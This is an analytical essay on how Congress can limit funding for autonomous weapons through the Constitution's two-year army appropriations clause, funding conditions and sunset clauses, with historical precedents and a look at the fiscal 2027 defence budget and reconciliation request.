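GAO (1973) reproduced much of Hoyt's reasoning in a letter to a congressman worried about Pentagon money that remained available for years. Hoyt argued that forts and heavy guns could take more than two years to make. Because the government may not promise money that Congress has not appropriated, he thought a broad reading of the two-year limit would prevent Congress from contracting for anything that took longer. He also noted that the Constitution gives Congress power to build forts and arsenals and to tax for the common defence without any time limit.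 He thought the framers would have said so plainly if they had wanted to restrict spending on weapons.

In 1948 the Air Force asked whether it could request aircraft funding that would remain available until spent. Attorney General Tom Clark relied on Hoyt's opinion and found no legal objection. After that, the limit applied essentially to personnel and to operations and maintenance, which Congress was funding one year at a time anyway. GAO called this a very strict construction of the clause, but said that Congress had followed it and that nobody seemed to have challenged it.

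The Supreme Court has not ruled on Hoyt's interpretation. In 2024 Justice Clarence Thomas quoted Hamilton's account of the clause in an opinion on how Congress funds a consumer protection agency, but the Court did not have to decide whether buying a gun counts as supporting an army.

Matthew Lawrence and Mark Nevitt, law professors at Emory University, criticize Hoyt's reasoning in Just Security's *The Constitution’s Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power*. They point out that his three-page opinion cited no founding-era dictionaries or statutes. Dictionaries of the time defined "support" broadly enough to include supplying whatever was needed. The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, required the states to raise soldiers and to "clothe, arm, and equip them", and Lawrence and Nevitt treat this phrase as nearly equivalent to "raise and support".

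The dictionaries are good evidence, but the Articles could support either side, because they listed arming and equipping separately from raising. An early draft of the Constitution gave Congress power to "raise armies" and "equip Fleets", which suggests that the drafters could refer to equipment explicitly when they wanted to. The early one-year appropriations are also inconclusive, since the clause has always allowed Congress to choose a shorter period.

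Hoyt's practical argument is weaker, because Congress can allow a long contract in which later payments depend on new appropriations. Lawrence and Nevitt note that federal grants routinely work this way. Hoyt's reading of the words is defensible, but it fits the purpose of the clause poorly, because a president who already has several years of weapons money has less need to ask Congress for more.

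### The 2025 budget law

Scholars returned to the clause after Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget law, through reconciliation in July 2025. Lawrence and Nevitt count $156 billion of four-year military money in the law. By their rough estimate, it lowered the share of military funding that complies with the clause from about 83% to 68%. Levy and McNellis put the law's Pentagon funding at $150 billion.

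Lawrence and Nevitt's percentages assume that the clause covers weapons. Under Hoyt's reading, much of the money is lawful because it pays for weapons and construction. Levy and McNellis think that only several billion dollars for personnel and operations would violate the clause. One example is section 20011, which provides $1 billion, available until 30 September 2029, for purposes that include deploying troops in support of border operations. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *Some Casual Unconstitutionality* (Balkinization, 2025) that this section violates even the narrow version of the clause. His argument is persuasive because Hoyt's reading still applies the time limit to money for troops and their operations.

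The narrow version still had some practical effect during the government shutdown of October 2025. Funding for military pay had expired on 30 September, and the administration needed another source. Roll Call reported that the clause was an obstacle to using the 2025 law's funds, so the Pentagon turned to research money with a two-year limit. Critics called that illegal because Congress had not provided the research money for pay.

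The four-year money has the same problem as the $900 million example. It will outlast both the Congress that sits from January 2027 and Trump's presidency. If that Congress wanted to cancel whatever the Pentagon had not committed, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

### Reviving the clause

In their forthcoming law review article, *Reviving the Military's Term Limit*, Lawrence and Nevitt argue that the two-year limit should again cover army equipment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Flashback On The Two-Year Clause* (2026). They emphasise that the clause restrains Congress rather than the president, by stopping one Congress from taking away later Congresses' chance to decide. They expect any revival to come indirectly. For instance, a future president might cite the clause as a reason not to spend money appropriated for four years on a deployment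 she opposed.

Levy and McNellis propose congressional rules under which any member could object to a bill that funds personnel or operations of the armed forces, or of immigration enforcement agencies, for more than two years. An objection would remove the money from the bill unless two-thirds of the chamber voted to keep it. The proposal exempts naval forces and does not cover weapons purchases, so it would not affect the $900 million for munitions.

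One objection to a broader revival is that manufacturers need stable orders. A company may have to build a factory, train workers and buy parts long before it delivers anything, and it will charge more if Congress might stop paying halfway through. The risk is real, and *Disappropriation* (Lawrence, 2020) describes how Congress had repeatedly failed to fund commitments it had written into permanent law.

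Lawrence and Nevitt accept that contractors would add a premium for this risk. They estimate that revival would cost at most about $20.3 billion a year, or 2.4% of defence spending. If the same percentage applied to the $900 million programme, the premium would be $21.6 million, the price of 144 munitions. Their estimate comes from other government programmes with two-year contracts or funding, some of which may be a poor guide to weapons factories with only one customer. The premium would probably be higher for a fighter aircraft that takes years to build than for a small munition whose software changes every few months. If so, long production runs are a weaker reason for exempting many AI weapons than they were for exempting forts.

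Settled practice is a stronger objection. The executive branch has followed Hoyt's reading for more than a century, and Congress has passed many budgets that depend on it. Lawrence and Nevitt reply that no amount of practice lets one Congress give away a power that belongs to the next. That is a good answer in principle, but a court would still hesitate to disrupt thousands of existing contracts. Lawrence and Nevitt also concede that the Supreme Court has been reluctant to enter fast-moving disputes over spending.

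Short time limits can also stop spending that most legislators support, because a dispute over something else may block the whole budget. A bipartisan bill, the Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026, would deal with this by funding agencies automatically in 14-day periods whenever their appropriations lapsed. In *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot*, Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell (2026) argue that the Constitution forbids this for the army because the funding could continue forever. GAO took the opposite view in the 1980s, reasoning that each activation would create a new appropriation. Whichever view is correct, if Congress did nothing under automatic funding, the munitions programme would keep its money until Congress voted to stop it.

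### Equipment or part of the army

In 1904, no one had to consider whether a gun could replace the soldier who fired it. Lawrence and Nevitt list the army's dependence on human soldiers among the conditions that once made neglect of the clause tolerable, and they mention "war without soldiers". They do not explain in detail how the clause should apply to machines, so the argument based on their remark is an inference.

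Under Hoyt's reading, Congress could fund guns many years ahead and still control the army, because guns were useless without soldiers and the funding for soldiers' pay expired. Autonomous weapons weaken that control because each strike needs far fewer people. If Congress refused to pay most of a brigade, the people who remained could still launch munitions bought with money appropriated earlier. Funding for machines that do soldiers' jobs should arguably expire at the same time as funding for soldiers' pay.

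Levy and McNellis give this some support because they define an army by its function. They would apply the clause to any permanent, centrally controlled force that can exercise continuous coercive power, including immigration agencies. They do not discuss machines. A loitering munition would fit their test badly because it flies for a couple of hours and destroys itself. An armed ground robot that guarded a checkpoint for months would fit it better. A president could also use such robots against Americans at home, which is what the framers feared from a standing army.

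The main argument against treating robots as part of the army is that weapons have always replaced soldiers. A machine gun could do the work of many riflemen, yet it is plainly equipment on Hoyt's reading. Congress would also keep some control even under the narrow reading, because robots need mechanics, fuel and software updates, and it would normally pay for much of this with one-year money for personnel and operations.

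Calling a robot part of the army would not make it a commander's delegate. The clause concerns whether an armed force can continue without Congress's consent, while delegate status determines who may use force and who answers for it. A robot could therefore reasonably count as part of the army under the clause and still be treated as a weapon when deciding who is responsible for its use.

The answer also depends on where the machine operates. In the table, the second column is based on the constitutional text and the 1904 and 1948 opinions, the third on Lawrence and Nevitt's broader reading, and the last on inference.

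| Machine | Purchase money under the executive's reading | Purchase money if the clause covers equipment | Case for treating the machine as part of the "army" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army loitering munition | No two-year limit | Two years at most | Weak, because it works like ammunition |
| Army ground robot | No two-year limit | Two years at most | Strongest, because it could hold ground and control people |
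| Air Force drone | No two-year limit | Probably two years at most | Moderate, because it can watch and attack a town but not occupy it |
| Navy uncrewed vessel | No limit | No limit | Very weak, because the Constitution treats the navy separately |

Even executive-branch lawyers accept that "armies" includes the Air Force, according to Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell, although the 1948 opinion exempted its aircraft purchases from the limit. The naval exemption is harder to justify for newer weapons. Madison's reasoning suits an uncrewed boat, but a drone launched from a ship can fly inland and attack a city. An administration that wanted long-term money for such drones could have the Navy buy them. The Marine Corps would be a difficult case because it belongs to the Department of the Navy but fights on land.

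The better view is that the battalion's munitions are equipment. A court might take the argument about ground robots more seriously, but probably only if the army had replaced much of its infantry with them. Congress can already limit the money for any weapon to one or two years, whether or not the Constitution requires it.

### Sunset clauses

Congress can also limit how long a legal power lasts by using a sunset clause, which ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless Congress renews it. Under the 1941 Lend-Lease bill, the president could sell or lease weapons to foreign governments and spend the proceeds on making more. The majority reports from the House and Senate committees cited Hoyt's opinion to defend this arrangement. Republicans on one committee called the arrangement unconstitutional and won an amendment that ended the relevant powers after two years.

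Lawrence and Nevitt see the amendment as a rejection of Hoyt's reading, but some members may have voted for it only because they distrusted President Roosevelt or wanted to review the programme. Either way, the opponents got a two-year limit without having to persuade a court that the Constitution required one.

A sunset clause could restrict the use of weapons already ordered, which an expired appropriation cannot do. Suppose Congress allowed the Army to use the munitions' autonomous mode only until the end of 2028. After that date, the 3,600 munitions already ordered would still be usable, but an operator would have to choose each target. The president's lawyers might object that this restricted how he commands his forces, as they might with any limit on use.

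The effect of a sunset clause also depends on what it ends. Representative Beyer's H.R. 9729 would require a person to verify targets, but unless Congress acted, that safeguard would expire after five years while the weapons remained.

### The War Powers Resolution

In 1973, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto, placing a time limit on fighting itself. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. As with an appropriation, the activity is supposed to end if Congress does nothing. But the resolution does not cut off funding on the sixtieth day, so a president who disputes that the limit applies can continue.

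American air operations in Libya in 2011 continued past 60 days. The Obama administration argued that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit did not apply because the operations did not amount to "hostilities". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the mission was limited, that American forces faced little danger, that escalation was unlikely and that the military means were modest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his argument as a precedent for avoiding the limit.

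The argument seems even better suited to autonomous weapons, since nobody is aboard them. If American units launched them at Libyan radars every night for six months, an administration could claim that its forces were never in enough danger for the 60 days to begin. Patell and Guest identify a similar gap in a 2014 bill, which would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. They point out that a strike with new AI-derived weapons might arguably involve no service members and end much sooner.

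The radar mission would be a harder case for the administration than Libya. The battalion's launch team might be within range of enemy artillery, and the enemy could retaliate against American bases elsewhere. Koh's argument relied on a low risk of escalation as well as on the safety of American forces, so the absence of a crew would not be enough to make it apply. Still, the executive would be the first to judge those risks. Congress could remove much of the doubt by defining hostilities according to the force the United States uses, whether or not Americans are in danger, so that the 60 days would start with the first strike.

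## Conditional and divided funding

A time limit takes effect only when the money runs out. To control a weapon before then, Congress can attach funding conditions, which bar a use of money or withhold part of it until someone takes a required step. It can also divide a programme's money so that no single vote funds it all from first experiment to last delivery.

### Bars, withheld money, travel limits and cuts

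A flat bar usually begins "None of the funds" and forbids the Pentagon to obligate or expend them on a named activity. Obligating money means committing it, usually by signing a contract, and expending it means paying it out. A bar on money authorised "by this Act" leaves the Pentagon free to use money from other laws, so drafters who want to cover that money too write "this or any other Act". The House's fiscal 2027 defence bill uses the narrower form to ban buying a warship from a foreign shipyard with funds authorised in that bill, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

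Congress can instead withhold part of a programme's money until an official sends it a document. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the same defence act, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has several such clauses. Section 837 would limit funds until the Pentagon supplies information about the industry that makes small drones. Section 216 would limit money for some test equipment until the Pentagon reports on a common design for instruments that test uncrewed vessels. Unless the clause lists what the report must contain, even a thin report releases the money. A certification is more demanding because a named official must state in writing that something is true, and a committee can later question that official about it.

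Travel limits apply the same method to officials' travel budgets. Madeline Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds many of them in the Senate bill. Section 802 would restrict travel funds until the defense secretary reports on how the Pentagon is changing the way it buys software. Two other sections would limit travel by the under secretary for research and engineering, and a fourth would limit the Air Force secretary's travel until he briefs Congress on a laboratory project. These limits are small and do not harm troops, so legislators can easily agree to them. A committee could use them to get overdue figures, such as how long operators spend reviewing each target, but they would do little to stop a weapon that a defense secretary badly wanted.

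A budget cut lowers a figure in the tables that accompany a bill. It slows a programme without setting any rule about how the weapon must work.

| Tool | Typical wording | What frees the money | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bar | "None of the funds" may go to a named activity | A new law, or the end of the bar's term | The activity gets no money |
| Withheld share | "Not more than 50 percent" until a report or certification | The document | The share stays locked and eventually expires |
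| Travel limit | The same, for one office's travel money | A report or briefing | Officials travel less and the weapon continues |
| Budget cut | A lower amount in a funding table | A later vote, or money from elsewhere | The programme gets less |

### Ways to divide a programme's money

The simplest way to divide funding is by year, which makes the Pentagon return to Congress for each instalment. For munitions in general, however, Congress is moving toward multiyear contracts. According to Field, the House bill would allow contracts of up to seven years for 13 munitions, including Tomahawk and Patriot missiles, and the Senate bill would allow multiyear contracts for 19 without specifying their length.

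Congress can also divide a weapon's funding by stage. It pays for research and testing from one set of accounts, for purchases from another, and for fuel, training and repairs from a third. For example, the House Appropriations Committee set aside $977 million in its fiscal 2027 bill to buy Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside piloted fighters. Funding for research on the same aircraft comes from a different account. Congress could therefore fund tests of an autonomous mode while refusing to buy any weapons that had it.

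Money for one weapon can also depend on several accounts and committees. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defence spending bill (2026) lists separate sums for Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force pay before any weapon. Congress can therefore hold back a weapon by not paying its crew, though this works less well for autonomous weapons.

When Congress funds defence through reconciliation, the armed services committees write that part of the bill instead of the appropriations committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The 2025 reconciliation law also lacked the usual statement matching each provision to a budget line, which makes it harder for legislators to see which sum pays for a particular weapon, and so to cut or restrict it. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested nearly all the money for Drone Dominance, its plan to expand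 drone production, through reconciliation. Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priority needs in the regular budget or a supplemental request.

Congress votes separately on authorising and appropriating money for a weapon. When the amounts differ, the Pentagon can generally spend what the appropriation provides, so a lower figure in the NDAA is usually only a recommendation. A "none of the funds" clause in the same act is much stronger because it legally prohibits the spending.

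### A $400 million drone programme

Suppose Congress appropriates $400 million, available for two years from 1 October 2026, for loitering munitions like the battalion commander's. Under the law, the Army may commit no more than half of the money until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees realistic weapons tests, certifies that an operator can stop an attack after a munition has begun its dive.

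The Army can spend the first $200 million at once. Meanwhile the testers fly munitions on a range and order them to abort. If the results satisfy the director, she signs the certificate and sends it to the defence committees, and the Pentagon's comptroller can then release the other $200 million without another vote in Congress. A committee that finds the certificate unconvincing can hold a hearing, but the law cannot give it the power to reject the certificate, because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983. Both chambers would have to pass a new law to withhold the money again.

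If nobody certifies, the second $200 million cannot be spent and expires on 30 September 2028. As with any expired money, the president would then need a new law to get it. The defense secretary might ask for a national security waiver. If Congress had written one into the clause, the secretary could release the money without the director's signature, which would make the test optional.

The first half is a bigger weakness because the Army could spend all $200 million on munitions before a single successful abort. At $150,000 each, that would buy 1,333, enough for 66 missions of twenty munitions each. Congress could prevent this by dividing the money by stage. If it gave $100 million for research and testing and withheld the remaining $300 million for purchases, the Army could buy only test munitions until the director signed.

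The wording of the certificate matters as much as the amount withheld. If it only requires operators to be able to stop an engagement over a working data link, the munitions could pass every test and still be impossible to recall over a jammed area. If it requires operators to be able to stop an engagement under jamming, a munition could pass only if it breaks off automatically when its link fails and the clause counts that as a stop by the operator.

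A meaningful certificate also requires a lot of testing. Thirty successful aborts in a row would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 in a row. The Senate committee's bill would make the same testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With so little funding, the office might certify late or after too few tests. The director is also a presidential appointee, so a president who disliked her decision could look for a replacement who would sign the certificate.

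### Anti-satellite tests in the 1980s

In the early 1980s the Air Force was developing a missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at satellites in low orbit. Congress responded with a condition in the fiscal 1984 defence authorisation act and tightened it the next year. The Air Force could not test the missile against an object in space until the president certified, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons with the Soviet Union. President Reagan sent the certification in August 1985. On 13 September the missile destroyed Solwind, an American research satellite.

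That December, Congress imposed a much harder condition in a spending law. The law barred funds for testing the missile "against an object in space" until the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested its own dedicated anti-satellite weapon since early October. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to such tests in 1983 and did not resume them, so Reagan could not make the certification. The Air Force had launched two target satellites days before the bar became law but never fired at them.

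Some testing remained legal under the bar, and in 1986 the Air Force flew the missile twice more, aiming its heat-seeking sensor at stars. But commanders could hardly rely on a weapon that had hit only one satellite, and Congress kept the bar in place in later years. The administration cancelled the missile in 1988, partly because of the bar and partly because of the missile's rising cost.

Reagan wanted the test and could meet the earlier condition by describing his own diplomacy, whereas the later condition depended on a foreign government doing something that American sensors could detect.

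### Low-yield nuclear weapons, 1993 to 2003

After the Cold War, some American weapons scientists suggested that small nuclear warheads might be useful against regional enemies. In November 1993, section 3136 of the fiscal 1994 defence authorisation act barred the secretary of energy, whose department designs American warheads, from conducting research and development "which could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The law made exceptions for work on the safety of existing weapons and on countering proliferation.

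This was a direct prohibition, not a limit on funds, and it had no end date. It lasted ten years, during which the United States produced no such weapon. It is less clear how much the law achieved, since the country had also stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and the armed forces were not pressing hard for new warheads.

The George W. Bush administration complained that the wording discouraged legitimate research. A physicist cannot always know at the outset what a study "could lead to", and government lawyers had reason to be cautious. In November 2003, in the fiscal 2004 act, Congress replaced the ban with a narrower limit, which allowed research but barred the department from starting engineering development of a low-yield weapon unless Congress specifically authorised it. Engineering development is a recognised stage with its own budget request, so it was easier to tell when the new limit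 applied.

Appropriators then restricted the money as well. For fiscal 2004 they provided $6 million for work on new warhead concepts but withheld $4 million of it until the administration delivered a plan for the nuclear stockpile. The following year they provided nothing for that work, although the president's own party controlled both chambers. The requirement for specific authorisation lasted until 2018, when Congress authorised a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, which the Navy had at sea by early 2020. The requirement forced Congress to decide whether to allow such a weapon, but could not stop a later Congress from approving one.

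### The landmine moratorium

The landmine case concerned a weapon that American forces already had. In February 1996, section 580 of a foreign aid spending law provided that the United States "shall not use antipersonnel landmines" for one year, starting three years after enactment. The section allowed mines along international borders and in demilitarised zones if troops marked and watched the minefields and kept civilians out.

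The three-year delay gave the armed forces time to prepare, but also gave opponents time to organise. Military leaders argued that the moratorium would endanger troops, particularly in Korea, where plans for stopping a North Korean invasion relied on mines. Congress repealed the moratorium in 1998, a few months before it was due to begin.

Congress had more success with mine exports. It banned them for one year in 1992 and repeatedly extended the ban over the next two decades. An export needs a buyer, a licence and a shipment, so officials can stop it at several points without telling a commander how to fight.

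### Why some limits held

The anti-satellite bar is the clearest success, and it had several advantages. It applied to a single act that was almost impossible to hide. It came before the weapon entered service, when Congress's constitutional authority is more secure. The programme also needed new money each year, so its supporters had to return to Congress, where opponents had a chance to renew the bar.

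The low-yield ban also came before any weapon existed, but the boundaries of the activity it restricted were unclear. The limits that followed its repeal were easier to apply because they were tied to a stage of development and to yearly budget lines. The landmine moratorium, by contrast, would have taken away an existing weapon that commanders were counting on, and no yearly funding request depended on whether they used it.

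However, a ban that must be renewed every year can lapse without the repeal vote that a permanent ban would require. In the early 1990s Congress also barred the Army from testing a large ground-based laser against satellites, but it let the ban lapse in 1995. The Army fired the laser at an American satellite in October 1997.

Congress is used to renewing funding restrictions each year, at least on subjects with steady support. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would extend four bans on using funds to move Guantanamo detainees or close the base. It would also extend a limit on funding research with certain academic institutions for a third year. The fiscal 2026 act continued that limit from the year before, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary from an association of research universities.

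### Conditions on autonomous weapons in 2026

Neither the fiscal 2026 defence act nor the 2027 bills seem to bar or withhold money specifically for weapons that select their own targets. The Institute for Law & AI's summary of the 2026 act's main AI provisions lists a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, but mentions no money withheld to enforce either.

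Two House members proposed rules on human control for the fiscal 2027 bill without attaching money to them. Representative Jill Tokuda's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* would have required human approval of the decision to operate a weapon, subject to a waiver by the defense secretary. The battalion commander could meet that rule by approving the launch. Representative Tom Barrett's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have required the secretary to prohibit AI in offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment". That is the directive's existing standard, so the radar mission could probably meet this rule too.

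The clauses that do restrict money cover related subjects. Section 837 deals with the small-drone industry and section 216 with test equipment for uncrewed vessels, and neither sets a rule on who chooses a target. The House bill would also ban buying or using certain humanoid robots, according to the table of contents on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. Another section would limit the retirement of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a crew flies remotely, so Congress also uses such clauses to keep drones in service.

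The largest reduction is to the drone wingman programme, Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The House bill would cut nearly $137 million from its research, according to MeriTalk, and the cut was already in the committee chairman's first draft in May. The table gives the total for the programme, including purchases, that the Congressional Research Service reported in September.

| Stage | Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
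|---|---|
| Pentagon request | $2.58 billion |
| NDAA passed by the House | $2.44 billion |
| NDAA approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee | $2.58 billion |
| Spending bill approved by the House Appropriations Committee | $2.54 billion |

The House cut is about 5% of the request. Neither MeriTalk nor the Congressional Research Service gives a reason for it, so it is not good evidence of an objection to autonomy. Committees often trim programmes that are late or have asked for money too early. Even if some members wanted to slow autonomous targeting, a cut of this kind lets the Air Force choose what to drop. It could keep the targeting software and fly fewer tests, which would make the aircraft less safe. The cut also may not survive. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that in early December Congress had still not settled the overall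 defence total, and Trump insisted that his request "cannot be cut!"

Senate appropriators, by contrast, proposed an additional $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, about 22 times the House cut, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. They would also move about $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation request into regular appropriations, which would at least let appropriators attach yearly conditions to the money. An amendment listed by the House Armed Services Committee would speed up funding for autonomous capabilities and their use in existing weapons.

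Limits on use seem harder to pass. Roll Call reported that in June the House committee voted 30 to 26 to reject a Democratic proposal to prohibit funding for one set of military operations. A condition on a weapon still in development might attract more votes, but the committees did not put one on autonomous targeting in 2026.

### Whether software offers an observable act

A bar on "testing software that selects targets" would depend heavily on the Pentagon's own account of what it was testing, because such tests are hard to observe from outside. A missile that hits a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track by radar, but a munition may look exactly the same whether its autonomous mode is on or off. People watching a drone wingman fly near a test range cannot see whether a person or the software chose its target. Engineers can also run thousands of simulated attacks before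 the first flight.

A ban on research would have the same problem as the low-yield ban, and probably to a greater degree. Research that "could lead to" autonomous targeting includes work on recognising vehicles in photographs, steering around obstacles and sorting radar signals. Much of this work has civilian uses, and some of it makes human-operated weapons more accurate. Lawyers applying the ban could either stop much harmless work or approve nearly all the research.

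Congress also could not easily copy the condition that depended on Soviet tests, because it is hard to establish whether a weapon acted autonomously. Outsiders still disagree, for example, about whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya chose their own targets. If Congress barred funding for American autonomous weapons until the president certified that China or Russia had used one, a president who wanted to release the money could accept whichever account supported certification.

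Some steps towards an autonomous weapon are easier to observe than others. A live shot at a target that no operator selected, for example, needs a range, a safety crew and a munition, and it leaves records in several offices. But banning such shots could lead to a less tested weapon rather than no weapon. The Air Force would not have trusted an anti-satellite missile it could not test, whereas an army might trust software that had only passed simulations. A legislature would do better to allow the tests and withhold the money for purchases and fielding.

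Buying and fielding weapons creates records of contracts, delivery dates and the units involved. The senior reviews under the Pentagon's directive also produce a dated decision by identifiable officials. Congress could bar any purchase of an autonomous weapon until the defense committees had received that decision and the test results behind it. The law would need its own definition of an autonomous weapon. Otherwise, a defense secretary could narrow the condition by rewriting the directive.

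Records could make the software's behaviour easier to check. The Senate committee's bill would require weapons to keep data on how they selected targets, and would set up a central record of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. If munitions carried out 600 simulated attacks during an exercise and inspectors found operator approvals for 588 of them, they would have twelve cases to investigate. This only works if the inspectors can trust the logs, and it works better in exercises, where the munitions survive, than in war.

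Software updates are the hardest part of certification. A satellite interceptor that passes its tests stays much the same until somebody rebuilds it, but a munition certified in October could have different targeting software by March. The Pentagon's preferred method for buying software calls for programmes to deliver new versions at least once a year and to keep developing after troops start using them, so the line between research and fielding is much less clear than it was for warheads. Congress could require a new certificate for every update that changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Someone outside the programme office should decide which updates those are, because the office would lose money and time whenever an update needed a new certificate.

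## How funding limits are avoided and who can enforce them

Even if Congress wrote a sound certification requirement for the $400 million munitions programme, the Army might still pay for the munitions with other funds. Officials may generally spend an appropriation only on its stated purpose, but Congress has allowed many exceptions, and presidents have sometimes found others.

### Transfers and reprogramming

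A transfer moves money from one appropriation account to another, for example from Army pay to research. Reprogramming moves it within an account, for example from one missile to another. In the 2018 law review article *Reviving the Power of the Purse*, Neumeister explains that modern defence appropriations provide lump sums for broad categories. Congress calculates those sums by adding up detailed lists, but the lists are not legally binding.

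The Pentagon reports larger shifts of funds to the defence committees and usually waits for their agreement, but it can make smaller ones without telling them. If the reporting threshold were $15 million, the Army could buy 100 munitions at $150,000 each, enough for five radar missions, without first telling Congress.

Presidents have used money that Congress had already appropriated to pay for operations it had not funded. Neumeister recounts that Richard Nixon used transferred Pentagon money to keep bombing Cambodia after American troops had left Vietnam. In 2011 Barack Obama paid for the air campaign in Libya entirely from existing appropriations. The House voted by a wide margin against supporting the campaign but could not pass a bill to cut off its money, so it continued.

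Congress usually limits the Pentagon's power to transfer funds. The defence spending act for fiscal 2019 let the Pentagon move up to $4 billion, but only for "unforeseen military requirements" and never for an item that Congress had "denied". Under such a rule, Congress has a reason to refuse a weapon explicitly, because if it only left the weapon out of a bill, the Pentagon could argue that Congress had not denied it.

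### Waivers, secret budgets and operating funds

Some funding limits allow the president to waive them. The Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008 restricts American military aid to governments that recruit children, but presidents have repeatedly waived it for countries such as Yemen and South Sudan. Using a waiver is lawful, but because a president can renew it every year, the restriction works more as a reporting requirement than as a limit.

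Secrecy makes a breach of funding limits harder to notice. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and leaves the details to classified documents. Congress can put binding limits in a classified annex that members of the defence committees can read. But those members cannot explain a violation to voters or get outside experts to help them find one.

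Operating funds are a less obvious way around a funding limit. The Pentagon's operation and maintenance accounts can pay for software subscriptions as well as fuel and repairs. If Congress barred only the use of procurement money for munitions that choose their own targets, the Army could buy ordinary munitions with procurement money and subscribe to the targeting software with operating money. The Pentagon already wants to use operation and maintenance funds for $12.3 billion of a $46 billion plan for AI computing. That plan is for infrastructure, not weapons. To prevent this workaround, a limit on autonomous targeting would need to cover every account.

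### Iran-Contra and outside money

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration supported the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress responded with funding limits known as the Boland amendments, after Representative Edward Boland. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money to overthrow that government. In October 1984 Congress barred any agency involved in intelligence activities from giving the Contras military support.

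The president's National Security Council staff then raised money elsewhere. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and private donors also contributed. In 1985 and 1986, American officials also secretly sold missiles to Iran and diverted several million dollars of the proceeds to the Contras. Defenders of the scheme argued that the 1984 limit did not bind the council's staff because the council was not an intelligence agency.

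The scheme became public in November 1986. An independent counsel obtained eleven convictions, mostly for deceiving Congress and investigators or for financial offences, but appeals courts overturned two. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in December 1992. No court convicted anyone of violating a Boland amendment, which carried no criminal penalty of its own.

Smaller sums from outside Congress still matter, even though foreign donors could hardly finance a $54 billion drone programme in secret. In October 2025 the Pentagon accepted a private gift of $130 million towards military pay during a shutdown. Its fiscal 2027 request also includes $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in AI hardware among other things. The fund would then be financed by its returns and by proceeds from government assets, without further appropriations. Congress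 would have to set the fund's conditions at the start, because it would receive no yearly request to bargain over.

### The $350 billion reconciliation request

Reconciliation is a lawful way to spend money, but it lets a majority avoid the negotiations in which lawmakers usually write funding limits. Both chambers first pass a budget resolution that sets how much committees may spend. The committees then write the bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate.

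For fiscal 2027, the administration requested about $1.1 trillion in annual defence funding and $350 billion through reconciliation. The figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Request | Yearly money | Reconciliation money | Share through reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense as a whole | $1,100 billion | $350 billion | 24% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion | 98% |
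| Golden Dome missile defence | $0.4 billion | $17.5 billion | 98% |

The reconciliation request for Golden Dome, a plan to defend the United States against missiles, consists of $17.1 billion for a dedicated fund and about $0.4 billion for construction.

The $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group covers more than autonomous weapons, and the public documents give no separate figure for weapons that select their own targets. Of the $53.6 billion in reconciliation money, the Pentagon would spend $16.9 billion on buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion on defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion on logistics. Another $4.5 billion would go to software and control systems that let machines work together, and $4.3 billion to personnel, exercises and support. Some of the uncrewed systems may be unarmed or have human pilots. Other programmes with autonomous functions, such as Collaborative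 Combat Aircraft, have their own budget lines.

Jules Hurst, acting head of the Pentagon comptroller's office, said the department put so much of the money into reconciliation because this would give it more choice about when to commit the funds, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). He added that the department used reconciliation for one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

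### How divided funding weakens the yearly check

Conditions in the yearly bills could leave nearly all of the group's money uncovered. For example, the Congressional Research Service says the reporting condition in section 837 of the Senate committee's defence bill would apply to the group. If the condition covered only the yearly request, it would affect $1.0 billion of $54.6 billion, less than 2%.

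The request also undermines the division between research and purchases by putting all $53.6 billion in one research line, although a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the money covers procurement, operations, training and sustainment too. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that research money can buy equipment but typically not in large lots, which is hard to reconcile with $16.9 billion for purchases. The single line would make it difficult for Congress to fund the tests but refuse the purchases.

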